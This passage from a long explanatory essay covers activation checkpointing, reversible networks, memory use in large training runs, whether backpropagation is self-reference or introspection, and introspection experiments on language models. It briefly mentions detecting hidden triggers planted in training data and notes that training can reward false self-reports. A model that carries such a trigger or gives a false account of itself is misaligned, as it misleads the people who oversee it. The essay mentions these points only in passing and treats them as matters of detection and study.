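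$$k + \frac{n}{k}$$

layers' worth of activations, $k$ for the stored points and $n/k$ for the segment in use. The total is smallest when $k = \sqrt{n}$, which gives $2\sqrt{n}$. With 100 layers, ten segments need 20 layers' worth of memory instead of 100. Five segments would need 25, and so would twenty.

Every layer now runs forward twice, which adds about one forward pass of computation to each training step. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, a step goes from three units of work to four, an increase of a third. Chen and colleagues used this method to cut the memory for a 1,000-layer image network from 48 GB to 7 GB.

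Memory use can fall further if the computer also checkpoints within each segment, within the pieces of each segment, and so on. In the extreme case, memory grows only with the logarithm of the depth. A 1,000-layer network would then need about ten stored points, but the recomputation could take as much work as ten forward passes.

Griewank and others studied checkpointing in automatic differentiation before it was used in deep learning, and Chen and colleagues credit that literature. James Martens and Ilya Sutskever had also already used the square-root scheme for recurrent networks, storing the activations at every $\sqrt{T}$-th step of a sequence of length $T$. Equal segments are best only when the layers are alike. *Optimal checkpointing for heterogeneous chains* (2019) presents a tool that measures the time and memory each layer takes, then looks for the plan with the least recomputation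 that fits a given memory limit.

In a transformer, the natural places to checkpoint are the boundaries between layers, because the input to a layer takes only $2sbh$ bytes, while everything inside the layer takes $114sbh$ in the GPT-3 example. The table compares the options for that example, using the overheads that Korthikanti and colleagues give.

| What the computer keeps | Per layer | 96 layers | Extra cost |
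|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.9 GB | 275 GB | none |
| Everything except the attention proportions | 0.86 GB | 82 GB | 2.7% more arithmetic |
| Only the input to each layer | 0.05 GB | 4.8 GB | 30–40% more time |

The last option also needs room for the full activations of one layer at a time, which is up to 2.9 GB here.

### Reversible networks

Checkpointing recovers activations by computing forward from earlier stored ones. In a reversible network, the computer can instead work backward from the output, so it doesn't need to store activations along the way. Ordinary layers don't allow this. For example, ReLU turns both −2 and −5 into 0, so the computer can't recover the input from the output alone.

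Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, get around the problem by splitting each layer's activations into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each half changes only by having something added to it, and that something depends only on the other half:

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1)$$

The computer can undo this by subtracting in the opposite order:

$$x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1), \qquad x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2)$$

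It already has $y_1$, so it can calculate $G(y_1)$ and subtract it to recover $x_2$. It can then calculate $F(x_2)$ and recover $x_1$. It only ever runs $F$ and $G$ forward, so they can be complicated functions with no inverse.

Suppose $F$ squares its input and $G$ is ReLU, neither of which has an inverse. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, then $y_1 = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $y_2 = 2 + 5 = 7$. Subtraction recovers the inputs, first $x_2 = 7 - 5 = 2$ and then $x_1 = 5 - 4 = 1$.

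The computer needs to hold the activations of only one of these layers at a time, however many the network has. The extra computation is about the same as for checkpointing, roughly a third more in theory, though Gomez and colleagues found it closer to a half on GPUs. The restriction on the network's design hardly reduced accuracy, although they had expected it to. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, their network misclassified 23.10% of images, against 23.01% for an ordinary network of similar size.

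#### Where reconstruction fails

Some operations discard information. For example, image networks often shrink the image partway through, and subtraction can't recover the lost detail. A typical network has only a handful of layers that do this, and Gomez and colleagues store the activations at those layers.

Randomness in $F$, such as dropout, is also a problem because running $F$ again with new random choices gives a different value to subtract. The computer could save the random choices and reuse them. Shravan (2026) instead turned dropout off when training the large reversible language model described in *Reversible Foundations*, arguing that removing randomness is more reliable than reproducing it.

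Rounding can also make the reconstruction inexact. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, $x_1$ is 0.4 and $F(x_2)$ is 100. The sum, 100.4, rounds to 100, so subtracting 100 gives 0 instead of 0.4. Real computers keep more digits, but the errors can build up over many layers. Gomez and colleagues measured the effect by computing gradients from both stored and reconstructed activations. The angle between the two gradients grew during training but stayed small, and networks trained either way performed almost identically. They also suggest making the reconstruction exact by storing the $x$ and $y$ values as fixed-point numbers, which all have the same number of decimal places.

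How much rounding error grows during reconstruction depends partly on how the layers change small disturbances. If a layer halves a disturbance on the way forward, undoing the layer doubles it. Over 20 such layers, a rounding error would grow about a millionfold. In *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified linear case and conclude that disturbances must neither grow nor shrink for both the forward pass and the reconstruction to be stable. This condition is narrow, and they note that a real network may need to amplify some patterns and damp others.

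Their language models nevertheless trained well. One of their designs calculates each layer from the two before it:

$$p_{l+1} = p_{l-1} + 2\eta f_l(p_l), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{l-1} = p_{l+1} - 2\eta f_l(p_l)$$

where $p_l$ is the list of activations after layer $l$, $f_l$ is a full transformer layer, and $\eta$ is a fixed step size. In the main experiments they used a variant that blends the two earlier layers in adjustable amounts. With 772 million weights, it reached a loss of 2.62 on unseen text, compared with 2.70 for an ordinary model. A smaller version, with 124 million weights, did very slightly worse than its ordinary counterpart. The savings in memory made room for batches about ten times larger. This more than paid for the extra computation, and a 96-layer model processed twice as many examples per second.

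### What large training runs do

Activations still take up a large part of the memory used in training. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives figures for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 685 billion weights. Training it on 256 GPUs without memory-saving measures takes 199.5 GB per GPU, including 131 GB for activations.

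NVIDIA's software recomputes only operations that take little computation to repeat, such as rescaling steps and activation functions. This saves 42.4 GB of memory per GPU and adds less than 5% to the computation, whereas recomputing every layer in full would add about 33%. Storing some activations with one byte per number instead of two saves about 16 GB more.

Another 26.3 GB comes from rearranging a formula. DeepSeek-V3, like Kimi K3, uses only a few of its specialised blocks at a time. It multiplies the output of each block, called an expert, by a proportion $p$. If $v$ is the list of activations entering the expert's last linear layer and $W$ is that layer's table of weights, then

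$$p\,(W v) = W\,(p\,v)$$

Both sides give the same result but require storing different values. On the left, $p$ multiplies $Wv$, so the gradient for $p$ requires $Wv$. On the right, $p$ multiplies $v$, which the computer can quickly recompute from values it has to keep anyway. The right side therefore saves memory with little extra computation.

Other developers have made similar choices. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes recomputing selected parts of each layer, after trials of full recomputation slowed training by "several tens of percent". The developers of Ling 2.0, a family of models with up to a trillion weights, used full recomputation, which took 25% more compute according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). They then used the same rearrangement to skip part of it, which sped up training by about 7% for their larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that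 lets developers mark individual lists of activations for recomputation. The software finds the smallest set of operations that rebuilds each list and runs them just before the backward pass uses the result.

Full recomputation remains useful when a model wouldn't otherwise fit in memory. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that it removed nearly two thirds of activation memory but only about a quarter of peak memory, because weights and other data take up memory too. It also cut training speed by about a fifth. They use it for their larger models.

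A training system can also move activations to the memory of the computer's main processor and fetch them back later. NVIDIA reports that this saved 10.7% of total memory on DeepSeek-V3 and reduced speed by 1.6%. Tao and colleagues tried it and gave it up because the connection between the two memories was too slow. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), on training with more than 10,000 GPUs, suggests why the results vary. Moving activations usually suits operations that are slow to repeat because they involve a lot of arithmetic, while recomputation suits quick ones such as rescaling.

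Reversible networks have also reached larger sizes. Shravan trained a model with 120 billion weights on a single machine with eight GPUs. The model fit partly because it was reversible and partly because Shravan stored most of the weights in compressed form and trained small additions to them. There is no ordinary model of that size to compare it with, because one would not have fit on the machine. Shravan left reversal off for the 2-billion-weight version, where memory was not the limit and reversal only slowed training.

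It can be hard to tell from a description of a training run which activations the computer stored. *Know What You Need* (2026), a paper on checkpointing, notes that software for the backward pass sometimes recomputes activations without this being explicit in its documentation or the accompanying paper.

### How long the record lasts

These methods let a network run the backward pass without a complete record of its own activations. With checkpointing at every layer, no such record exists at any point in the backward pass. The computer recomputes the last layer's activations, uses them, frees the memory, and moves on to the layer before. In a reversible network, it may recover the activations from the output without having stored any from the layers in between.

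Storing, recomputing and reconstructing activations all give the same gradient, apart from rounding errors, as long as the activations are correct. Recomputed activations have to come from the same input, weights and random choices as the originals, so the computer can't update a layer's weights until it has finished recomputing with them.

The stored activations are out of date once the weights are updated, because they describe how the old weights responded to one batch of examples. The computer discards them and starts the next step with a new batch. The changes to the weights remain, and many training methods also keep running averages of past gradients, but ordinary training gives the network no way to look up what its units did on an earlier example.

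## Whether a training step is self-reference or self-examination

A training step uses a record of a network's own activity to change that network, so people understandably describe it as "self-reference" or "introspection". These words can mean different things. A weak claim is that each update depends on the network's own output. A stronger claim is that some process reads the network's internal states, and a still stronger one is that the network itself can use what that process reads. Ordinary backpropagation satisfies the weak claim, but so does fitting a straight line to a few points. Backpropagation also reads the network's internal states, but except in some unusual designs, the network can't use what is read.

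Part of the idea's appeal predates deep learning. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), Aaronson recalls that many young readers of Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* came away thinking the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference and "strange loops". One reader replied to Aaronson that the loops in today's language models either emerge by themselves or are added deliberately, and are "clearly not necessary in principle".

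### A loop written out in time

Write $W_t$ for all the weights before training step $t$. The forward pass uses $W_t$ and an example to compute activations and an error. The backward pass uses these to compute the gradient, $\nabla L(W_t)$, and gradient descent with step size $\eta$ then gives

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t)$$

Programmers usually write a training step as a line of code that sets $W$ to $W$ minus a multiple of the gradient. The $W$ on the right is the old value, so the line isn't circular, even though the same name is on both sides. If both were the same number, the equation would be true only where the gradient is zero and the step leaves $W$ unchanged.

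A truly circular step would use the gradient at the *new* weights, and some optimisation methods do this. Suppose there is a single weight of 1, an input of 1, a target of 3 and a step size of 0.1. The ordinary step uses the old error, −2, and moves the weight to 1.2. In the circular step, the new weight $w$ must satisfy $w = 1 - 0.1(w-3)$, which gives about 1.18. The computer has to solve this equation because $w$ appears on both sides, whereas ordinary training calculates the new weight from values it already has.

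Training is a loop only in the sense that a recurrent network is one. When we unroll it, $W_0$ produces an error that produces $W_1$, which produces another error that produces $W_2$, and so on. It becomes a loop when we treat all of these as one network that persists through its changes, which is reasonable. A person who reads an old diary and changes a habit is also a series of earlier and later states, and nobody would deny for that reason that the person had examined their own life. So the self-examination reading doesn't require any step to be circular.

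A second step in the two-weight network shows how one update affects the next. The first step moved the weights from 2 and 0.5 to 2.1 and 0.9, and the output from 1 to 1.89. The second step uses the same input, 1, and the same target, 3. The output's error signal is now 1.89 − 3 = −1.11, compared with −2 in the first step. Since the example hasn't changed, the whole difference comes from the weights that the first step produced. The gradient for $w_2$ is −1.11 × 2.1 = −2.33, and the gradient for $w_1$ is −1.11 × 0.9, or about −1. The new weights are about 2.2 and 1.13, and the output is 2.49.

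Now suppose the computer kept using the original error of −2 at every step and did everything else as usual.

| Steps taken | Output, with the error recalculated | Output, with the error fixed at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 4.52 |

With a fixed error, the output happens to land near the target after two steps and then overshoots it. Recalculating the error makes the changes shrink as the output approaches 3.

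### Backpropagation as a memory that generates its own contents

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, call backpropagation "a self-referential process", and they mean something close to the left-hand column of that table. They treat each layer as an associative memory, which stores pairs of items and uses one item (the key) to retrieve the other (the value). The keys are the activations that enter the layer, and the values are the layer's error signals. In the notation used here, the new weights of layer $l$ are

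$$W_l^{\text{new}} = \arg\min_W \left( \langle W a_{l-1},\, \delta_l\rangle + \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\lVert W - W_l\rVert^2 \right)$$

where "arg min" means the $W$ that makes the expression as small as possible. The first term multiplies each of the layer's outputs by its error signal and adds up the results. It gets smaller as the outputs move in the direction that lowers the loss. The second term is a penalty that grows with the distance from the old weights.

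To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero. This gives $\delta_l\,a_{l-1}^{\mathsf T} + (W - W_l)/\eta = 0$, and therefore

$$W_l^{\text{new}} = W_l - \eta\,\delta_l\,a_{l-1}^{\mathsf T}$$

which is ordinary gradient descent. For $w_2$ in the first step of the two-weight network, the activation is 2 and the error signal is −2, so the expression to minimise is $-4w + 5(w-0.5)^2$. It is smallest at 0.9, the same value as before.

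The formula therefore describes a familiar update in a new way. This description has some merit. After many steps, the weights equal their starting values minus $\eta$ times the sum of all the products $\delta_l\,a_{l-1}^{\mathsf T}$, so every example has contributed to them. But one cannot look up an old error in the weights. After the first step, an activation of 2 passing through $w_2$ gives 1.8, not the error of −2. The starting weight contributes 1 of that 1.8 and the step contributes 0.8, and later steps will change the weight again.

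Behrouz and colleagues point out that the error signals depend on the weights, so the memory helps to generate the values it then stores. They therefore warn against treating the signals as values calculated in advance. On that view, each layer would simply store pairs that came from outside, much as in Hebb's rule. They are correct, and the two columns of the table show how much this matters. But the point applies only across successive steps, because within a single step the formula treats $\delta_l$ as a fixed list of numbers.

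The same paper describes error signals as a measure of "surprise", which is harder to defend. In the earlier example where $w_1$ started at −2, the output was 0 instead of 3, yet the hidden unit's error signal was zero because ReLU had switched the unit off. By this measure, the hidden layer's surprise was zero even though the output was badly wrong. An error signal can be zero because the answer is right or because a small change in the unit's total input would have no effect.

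Behrouz and colleagues also say that the ordinary update takes no account of the current state of the weights. This is compatible with the claim about self-reference, because the weights help determine the error signal, but once the computer has that signal, it makes the same change whatever the weights are. The proposed alternative replaces the first term with half the squared difference between the layer's output and the negative of its error signal. For $w_2$, this gives $\tfrac12(2w-2)^2 + 5(w-0.5)^2$, which is smallest at about 0.64. The weight moves less than before because its output, 1, is already halfway to the value to be stored, 2. The new description did, then, suggest a different learning rule.

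Readers disagree about how much the new description adds. A critic in the online forum thread *Introducing Nested Learning* calls it a "mathematical reframing of optimizers" with modest results and too many terms from neuroscience. SensorimotorAI's *Nested Learning*, a summary of a talk by Behrouz, is enthusiastic about the framework but reports that some neuroscientists told him it matched their view of the brain exactly, while others told him it was all wrong. For plain gradient descent, the critic is right that the description is a reframing, because the new formula is equivalent to the old one and so doesn't make backpropagation any more introspective.

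### A network that reads and rewrites its own weights

Behrouz and colleagues credit the idea of a self-referential process to a 1993 paper, but its author had something more demanding in mind. Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, describes a recurrent network with extra units that connect it to its own errors and weights. Some input units receive the difference between each output and its target. Every connection also has an address, which is a binary number. A group of "analysing" units puts out an address, and at the next time step a special input unit takes on the value of the weight at that address:

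$$\text{val}(t+1) = \sum_{i,j} g\!\left(\lVert \text{ana}(t) - \text{adr}(w_{ij})\rVert^2\right) w_{ij}(t)$$

Here $\text{ana}(t)$ is the list of analysing units' activations, $\text{adr}(w_{ij})$ is a weight's address, and $g$ is a function that equals 1 when the two match and is close to 0 otherwise. A group of "modifying" units puts out a second address, and one more unit puts out an amount, $\Delta$, to add to the weight there:

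$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\, g\!\left(\lVert \text{adr}(w_{ij}) - \text{mod}(t)\rVert^2\right)$$

Suppose four weights of 0.5, 2, −1 and 3 have the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the analysing units output 1 and 0, the special input unit takes the value of the weight at address 10, which is −1, at the next step. If the modifying units output 0 and 1 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, the weight at address 01 increases from 2 to 2.1. A network with a million connections needs 20 units for each address, because 20 binary digits give just over a million combinations.

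The connections that control the reading and writing have addresses too, so the network can change the way it changes itself. Gradient descent still sets the weights with which the network begins each sequence. It adjusts them after a sequence ends, accounting for all the changes the network made to itself during it.

Schmidhuber writes that some earlier designs, in which one network learned to change the weights of another, "could not be called 'self-referential'" because some of their weights could change only by conventional gradient descent. In ordinary backpropagation, all the weights change only in that way, so by his standard it is not self-referential either.

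His network is as easy to unroll as any other. The special input unit receives at step $t+1$ the value that a weight had at step $t$, so nothing is circular. The difference is that the value arrives as an input, where it can affect what the network does next. Schmidhuber presented the design as a thought experiment, reported no results from running it, and acknowledged its drawbacks. The storage it needs for learning grows with the square of the number of connections, so a thousand connections need around a million stored numbers. The design also has unusually many local minima, which are settings where every small change makes the loss worse even though much better settings exist elsewhere.

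### Linear regression also depends on its own output

If "self-reference" only requires each update to depend on the system's own output, linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, can qualify. Suppose the line passes through the origin, so the prediction is $wx$, and the data are 3 at $x = 1$ and 5 at $x = 2$. Starting from $w = 1$, the predictions are 1 and 2, and the errors are −2 and −3. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the gradient is (−2 × 1) + (−3 × 2) = −8, and a step size of 0.1 moves $w$ to 1.8. The new predictions give errors of −1.2 and −1.4, so the gradient is −4 and the next step moves $w$ to 2.2. With further steps, $w$ approaches 2.6.

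Training the line satisfies every part of the weak claim, because the line's output determines the update, and the update changes the output that will determine the next update. Behrouz and colleagues apply their memory formula to a single linear layer, so by their account the line is also a memory of its own errors.

A formula also gives the best line directly. It multiplies each $x$ by its value, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squares of $x$, which here gives (3 + 10) ÷ (1 + 4) = 2.6. This method gives the same line without making any predictions, so it has no output of its own to depend on. Only the other method depends on its own output, and the finished line doesn't show which method someone used.

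### Reading the network's internal states

Backpropagation does more than this simple regression. It uses hidden activations and calculates how much a change in each hidden unit's activation would affect the loss. That is a kind of assessment, so "examination" isn't an absurd word for it. If the backward pass is seen as a second network, one could even say that half of a larger network examines the other half.

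However, the training doesn't depend on this inspection. Estimating gradients by finite differences would produce practically the same weights without inspecting any hidden activations. So if backpropagation is self-examination, the examination itself makes practically no difference to the trained network.

Reading internal states is also common in computing. A backup program reads every weight in a network when it copies the network to disk. Unlike the backup program, backpropagation evaluates the values it reads by their effect on the loss, but the people who designed the training chose the loss and supplied the targets.

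#### The gradient as introspection

*Introspective Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) defines introspection as measuring how a network's weights would have to change if a given label were the right one. The measurement is the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a spoonbill. To answer the question "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the method treats "flamingo" as the correct label and calculates the gradient for the last layer. It does this for every class. A second, smaller network then takes all the gradients as input and makes the final decision, while the first network's weights stay unchanged.

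The error signals for a softmax output follow the same rule as before, with the supposed label in place of the correct one. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the supposed label is the second class, the error signals are 0.98, −0.99 and 0.01. Only the entries for the predicted class and the supposed class are large. Prabhushankar and AlRegib found this pattern in a network that recognises digits. When they gave it a 5 and supposed that the answer was 0, the gradient was close to zero except in the parts for 5 and 0. Because the gradients for different supposed labels hardly overlap, one backward pass can produce them all.

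They report that the two-network system was 4% more robust on noisy images and 42% less prone to calibration errors, which are mismatches between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Their analysis predicts no improvement on images like those in the training set, because the gradients add no new information there. The last layer's gradients can't contain anything that wasn't already available from the forward pass, since each is an error signal times a hidden activation. The gradients may still present that information in a form the second network can use more easily.

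By this definition, every backward pass in ordinary training is also introspection, but we learn nothing new about training from this because it simply follows from the definition. The second network is more interesting because, if we count both networks as one system, that system measures part of itself and uses the measurement to make a decision. An ordinary network in training does nothing equivalent.

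### Whether the network can use what was read

In ordinary training, the network never receives its error signals or gradients as inputs. The computer uses them to change the weights and then discards them. After one step, the two-weight network has weights of 2.1 and 0.9. If a programmer had typed in these numbers instead, every later forward pass would have been the same, so the network contains no record that an error of −2 produced them.

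There is also a problem of timing. The forward pass comes first, and it is the same calculation whether or not a backward pass follows. Suppose the training program crashes between the two. Everything that happened in the network up to that moment is exactly what would have happened in a completed step. So no unit in the network can detect the backward pass while processing the example. (Dropout is a partial exception, because programs normally use it only in training, and the missing activations could in principle reveal that training is under way. But this clue comes from the forward pass, and it would be there even if the program crashed.)

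One reply is that a network may not need to detect the backward pass directly, because its weights may carry statistical traces of recent training. People can often tell that a movement is well practised without remembering the practice. Similarly, a network partway through learning a set of texts may respond to them differently from one that has never seen them or has finished learning them. During fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), the biases might shift before anything more specific does, and other parts of the network might detect the shift. This evidence of training wouldn't need to be conclusive to affect the network's behaviour.

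The size of modern training runs makes this harder. One update to a large language model may average the gradients from millions of passages of text, so each passage leaves only a faint trace. The model may also see each passage just once, or a few times at long intervals. Traces should be easier to detect after repeated fine-tuning on small datasets, and researchers could test that. But even a strong trace would only be evidence of past training. It wouldn't give the network access to the backward pass that is about to happen, so the timing argument still holds.

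Language models seem able to report some of what training has done to them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes current models as having "some privileged access to their own learned behaviors", but warns that their reports are often unreliable. Its researchers developed "introspection adapters", a form of fine-tuning that teaches models to describe these behaviours, to uncover problems such as hidden triggers that someone planted in the training data. Such reports are about the result of training, and a model could give them without any access to the training process, just as someone can know that they have a strong accent without any access to how they acquired it.

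#### Weights that change in real time

Another argument links introspection to learning. When people reflect, thoughts far removed from the senses interact repeatedly, and the resulting changes in the brain may make those thoughts more consistent with one another. A language model's weights are fixed while it answers a question about itself, so its reflection can't have this effect, although something similar might happen during training. The argument also includes a comparison between backpropagation and the more local learning that brains seem to use. Its conclusion is that we shouldn't read a model's self-reports as we would a person's.

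A sceptic can reply that accurate self-knowledge is useful to any system that has to manage its own thinking, so thorough training might well produce it. If a learning method leaves parts of a mind largely unoptimised, those parts are more likely to produce noise than accurate introspection. But training can also reward a false self-report if people prefer it to the true one.

Changing weights and having access to one's own states are separate matters, whatever the right answer about self-reports. A network in training can't read the changes to its weights, while a language model with fixed weights can read the words it has already produced to find and correct mistakes.

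#### Designs that do use the reading

Some methods put a training step inside a larger calculation. In one kind of meta-learning, or learning to learn, the computer looks for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. The single weight from earlier starts at 1, with a target of 3 and a step size of 0.1, and one step moves it to 1.2. If it had started at 1.01, it would have ended at 1.209, so the final weight changes 0.9 times as fast as the starting weight. The slope of the loss at 1.2 is −1.8, so the loss after the step changes with the starting weight at a rate of −1.8 × 0.9 = −1.62. Finding this number takes a backward pass through the training step, but the training program still uses the result, and the network has no more access to it than before.

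A learned optimiser goes further, because it is a network that takes gradients as inputs and outputs changes to weights. The gradients usually belong to a different network, but in Schmidhuber's design the network that receives the errors is also the one that changes.

Gwern has proposed a stranger case, a network with no inputs. It has to learn its data in a fixed order, and its place in the sequence is implicit in how much training it has had. Only the weights change from one step to the next, so the network's output has to depend on traces that training left in them.

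Other networks learn while they are in use. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention with no softmax, keeps a table $M$ and adds to it at each position in a text:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t\,k_t^{\mathsf T}$$

where $k_t$ is the key and $v_t$ the value. Suppose the table starts at zero, and the key (1, 0) arrives with the value 5, followed by the key (0, 1) with the value 7. The table is now (5, 7), and a query of (0, 1) returns 7. Behrouz and colleagues show that each addition is equivalent to a step of gradient descent on a simple objective inside the layer. In that sense the layer trains $M$ while the network reads.

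If the key (1, 0) then appears again with a value of 6, plain addition turns the stored 5 into 11. A variant called the delta rule first looks up the stored 5 and adds only the difference, 1, to make 6. The network uses a reading of its own stored state to correct that state within a forward pass. This meets the strong standard, but only for one table of numbers.

Behrouz and colleagues build on this idea in Hope, a model that learns how to modify itself. As SensorimotorAI describes, different parts of it update at different rates, from every token (a word or part of a word) to every hundred thousand tokens. In one test, the model had to learn two unfamiliar languages at once from the text it was given, which ordinary models do very badly. With three update rates, Hope did almost as well as when it learned one language at a time. This is good evidence that learning at inference can work,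 but it doesn't show whether such a model could report anything about how it learned.

### Introspection without a backward pass

Most recent experiments on introspection in language models study inference, when the weights are fixed and there is no error to send back. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers added the pattern of activations for a known concept, such as "dog", to a model's activations as it worked. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* points out that asking the model "What are you thinking about?" would prove little, because the added pattern makes the word "dog" more likely and the model might say it without noticing anything unusual. The researchers therefore asked first whether anything had been altered, and only then what it was. The model identified alterations more often than chance would explain.

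According to the experiment's abstract, reproduced in the online post *response to introspective awareness research*, this finding holds only in "certain scenarios", and the researchers intervened because conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from a plausible invention. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model can do this without internal feedback because information about the altered state passes forward to later layers and into the text. That would make it almost the opposite of a training step, because the information goes forward, where the model can use it, and no weight changes.

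In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) looked for a match between a model's words and its activations. He asked models to make 1,000 numbered observations of their own processing in a single answer, and to invent words for what they found. In 50 runs of a Llama 3.1 model, the overall size of the activations changed less from one token to the next in runs with more "loop" words (a correlation of 0.44). When the same model wrote about things such as roller coasters, it used "loop" words nine times as often, but the correlation was only 0.05. A second model, Qwen 2.5-32B, came up with different words, such as "mirror", which matched a different measure of its activations.

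A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation, so these words are at best a rough guide. Repetitive text could also explain the correlation, since a model that gets stuck repeating itself might both use more "loop" words and have steadier activations. The comparison with roller coasters makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model describing a roller coaster is unlikely to get stuck the way it can when listing 1,000 observations.

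*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an online essay, notes that it is hard to define introspection in a way that excludes behaviour we wouldn't ordinarily call introspective. Access to internal states can't be enough, because a language model uses its hidden activations for everything it does, including adding two numbers. A stricter definition could require a separate process that monitors this computation and can fail while the computation keeps working.

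Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, set a much stricter standard for introspection. They start from a theorem by the mathematician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain and use a complete description of itself. A simple example is a program that prints its own code. One part of it acts and the other describes, and the program uses the description both as instructions and as text to copy. Zhang and colleagues call a program introspective if it can simulate its own operation in this way. To improve itself fully, a language model would need an adequate description of its own weights and of the machinery that runs them.

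They conclude that current models show only "quasi-introspection", and suggest that the models' incomplete access to themselves and one-way processing may be among the reasons. This is their judgement of the evidence, and they say it doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. A gradient wouldn't meet their standard either, because many different networks could have the same gradient.

### Consciousness during training

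Some people go further and ask whether training could involve experience. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes access consciousness, the ability to notice and report one's own mental states, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to have them. Evidence about one isn't automatically evidence about the other.

According to recurrent processing theory, consciousness requires the brain to feed its more advanced interpretations back into the earlier stages that produced them. In vision, for example, colour helps to identify an object, and the object's identity then helps to settle what colour it is. Transformers lack this kind of feedback because they process each token in one direction through their layers, although they do take in the text they have already written. During training, the backward pass sends signals from later layers to earlier ones, but these signals only change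 the weights, which affects how the network interprets later examples and not the current one. On a straightforward reading of the theory, then, training doesn't make a transformer conscious.

Predictive processing, by contrast, holds that a mind constantly predicts what it will sense next and uses its errors to revise its model of the world. If experience depends on errors changing the weights, then today's language models could be conscious only during training, since their weights are fixed afterwards. This conclusion depends on what "revise" means. A brain can correct its current guess about what it is seeing by changing its activity, long before any synapse changes, and a language model's activations also change as it reads. The theory would also need a further condition, because linear regression revises a weight in response to prediction errors and hardly anyone thinks it has experiences.

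A more general objection applies to any theory that relies on loops. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018), in *The Unfolding Argument*, start from the mathematical result that both recurrent and feedforward networks can produce any pattern of inputs and outputs. If a recurrent network can explain what people report in an experiment on vision, so can some feedforward network. They conclude that recurrence isn't necessary to explain such cases, and add that it isn't sufficient either, since the knee-jerk reflex involves a loop and is unconscious.

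Defenders of these theories can answer that consciousness depends on how a system produces its behaviour, which may differ between two systems with the same outputs. The objection is strongest if behaviour, including what people say about their experience, is the only evidence we have. It also concerns a feedforward network that someone actually builds, which could be far larger than the recurrent one it replaces. Unrolling a training run on paper only produces a diagram, which shows a new set of weights for every step. The computer still writes each new weight over the old one in the same memory.

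## What information a synapse in the brain can use

A synapse can use only what is physically present there, whereas a computer program updating a weight can read any other number in memory. Spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, arrive from the sending cell. The receiving side has a voltage and a calcium level, which depend partly on activity in the rest of that cell. Chemicals such as dopamine may also arrive from elsewhere. The synapse also has its own current strength and some chemical residue of recent activity. An error signal is available only if another part of the brain supplies one.

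### Hebbian learning

The general form of Hebb's rule, as *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space* describes it, is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, f(O_j)\, g(O_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $f$ and $g$ are fixed functions of the sending and receiving cells' activations.

Suppose we apply the rule to the two-weight network with a learning rate of 0.1, and $f$ and $g$ leave the activations unchanged. The activations on either side of $w_1$ are 1 and 2, and those on either side of $w_2$ are 2 and 1, so both weights increase by 0.2. The output rises from 1 to 2.2 × 0.7 = 1.54. If the target is 3, the loss falls. If the target is 0, the rule makes the same changes, but the loss rises from 0.5 to about 1.19.

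Plain Hebbian learning is also unstable. If a unit's activation is its weight times an input of 1, each repetition at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 10%, and 50 repetitions multiply it by about 117. Most Hebbian models therefore need an extra mechanism to restrain very active cells, as Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*. With this restraint, the rule can still learn patterns that recur in its inputs, and it underlies many classical models of learning without targets.

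### Spike timing

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity applies Hebb's idea to individual spikes. If $\Delta t$ is the time from the sending cell's spike to the receiving cell's spike, a standard version is

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

The synapse grows stronger if the sending cell fires before the receiving cell, when it could have helped cause the receiving cell's spike, and weaker if it fires after. The constants $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the maximum strengthening and weakening, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ set how quickly each effect fades as the time between the spikes grows.

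*Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* gives the width of this window as tens of milliseconds. With a $\tau_+$ of 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61% of the largest change, but a gap of one second produces essentially none. A window this short makes behaviour hard to explain, since reaching for an object or walking into a room takes seconds. The window may be wider in natural conditions, as Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026) report that irregular firing and bursts of spikes extend it to behavioural timescales.

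### Three-factor rules

A three-factor rule adds a modulating signal to the activity of the two cells, and an eligibility trace to cover the delay before that signal arrives. *Meta-SpikePropamine*, a study of simulated spiking networks, writes the trace in a form equivalent to

$$E_{ij}(t+1) = \gamma\,E_{ij}(t) + \alpha\, f(O_j)\, g(O_i)$$

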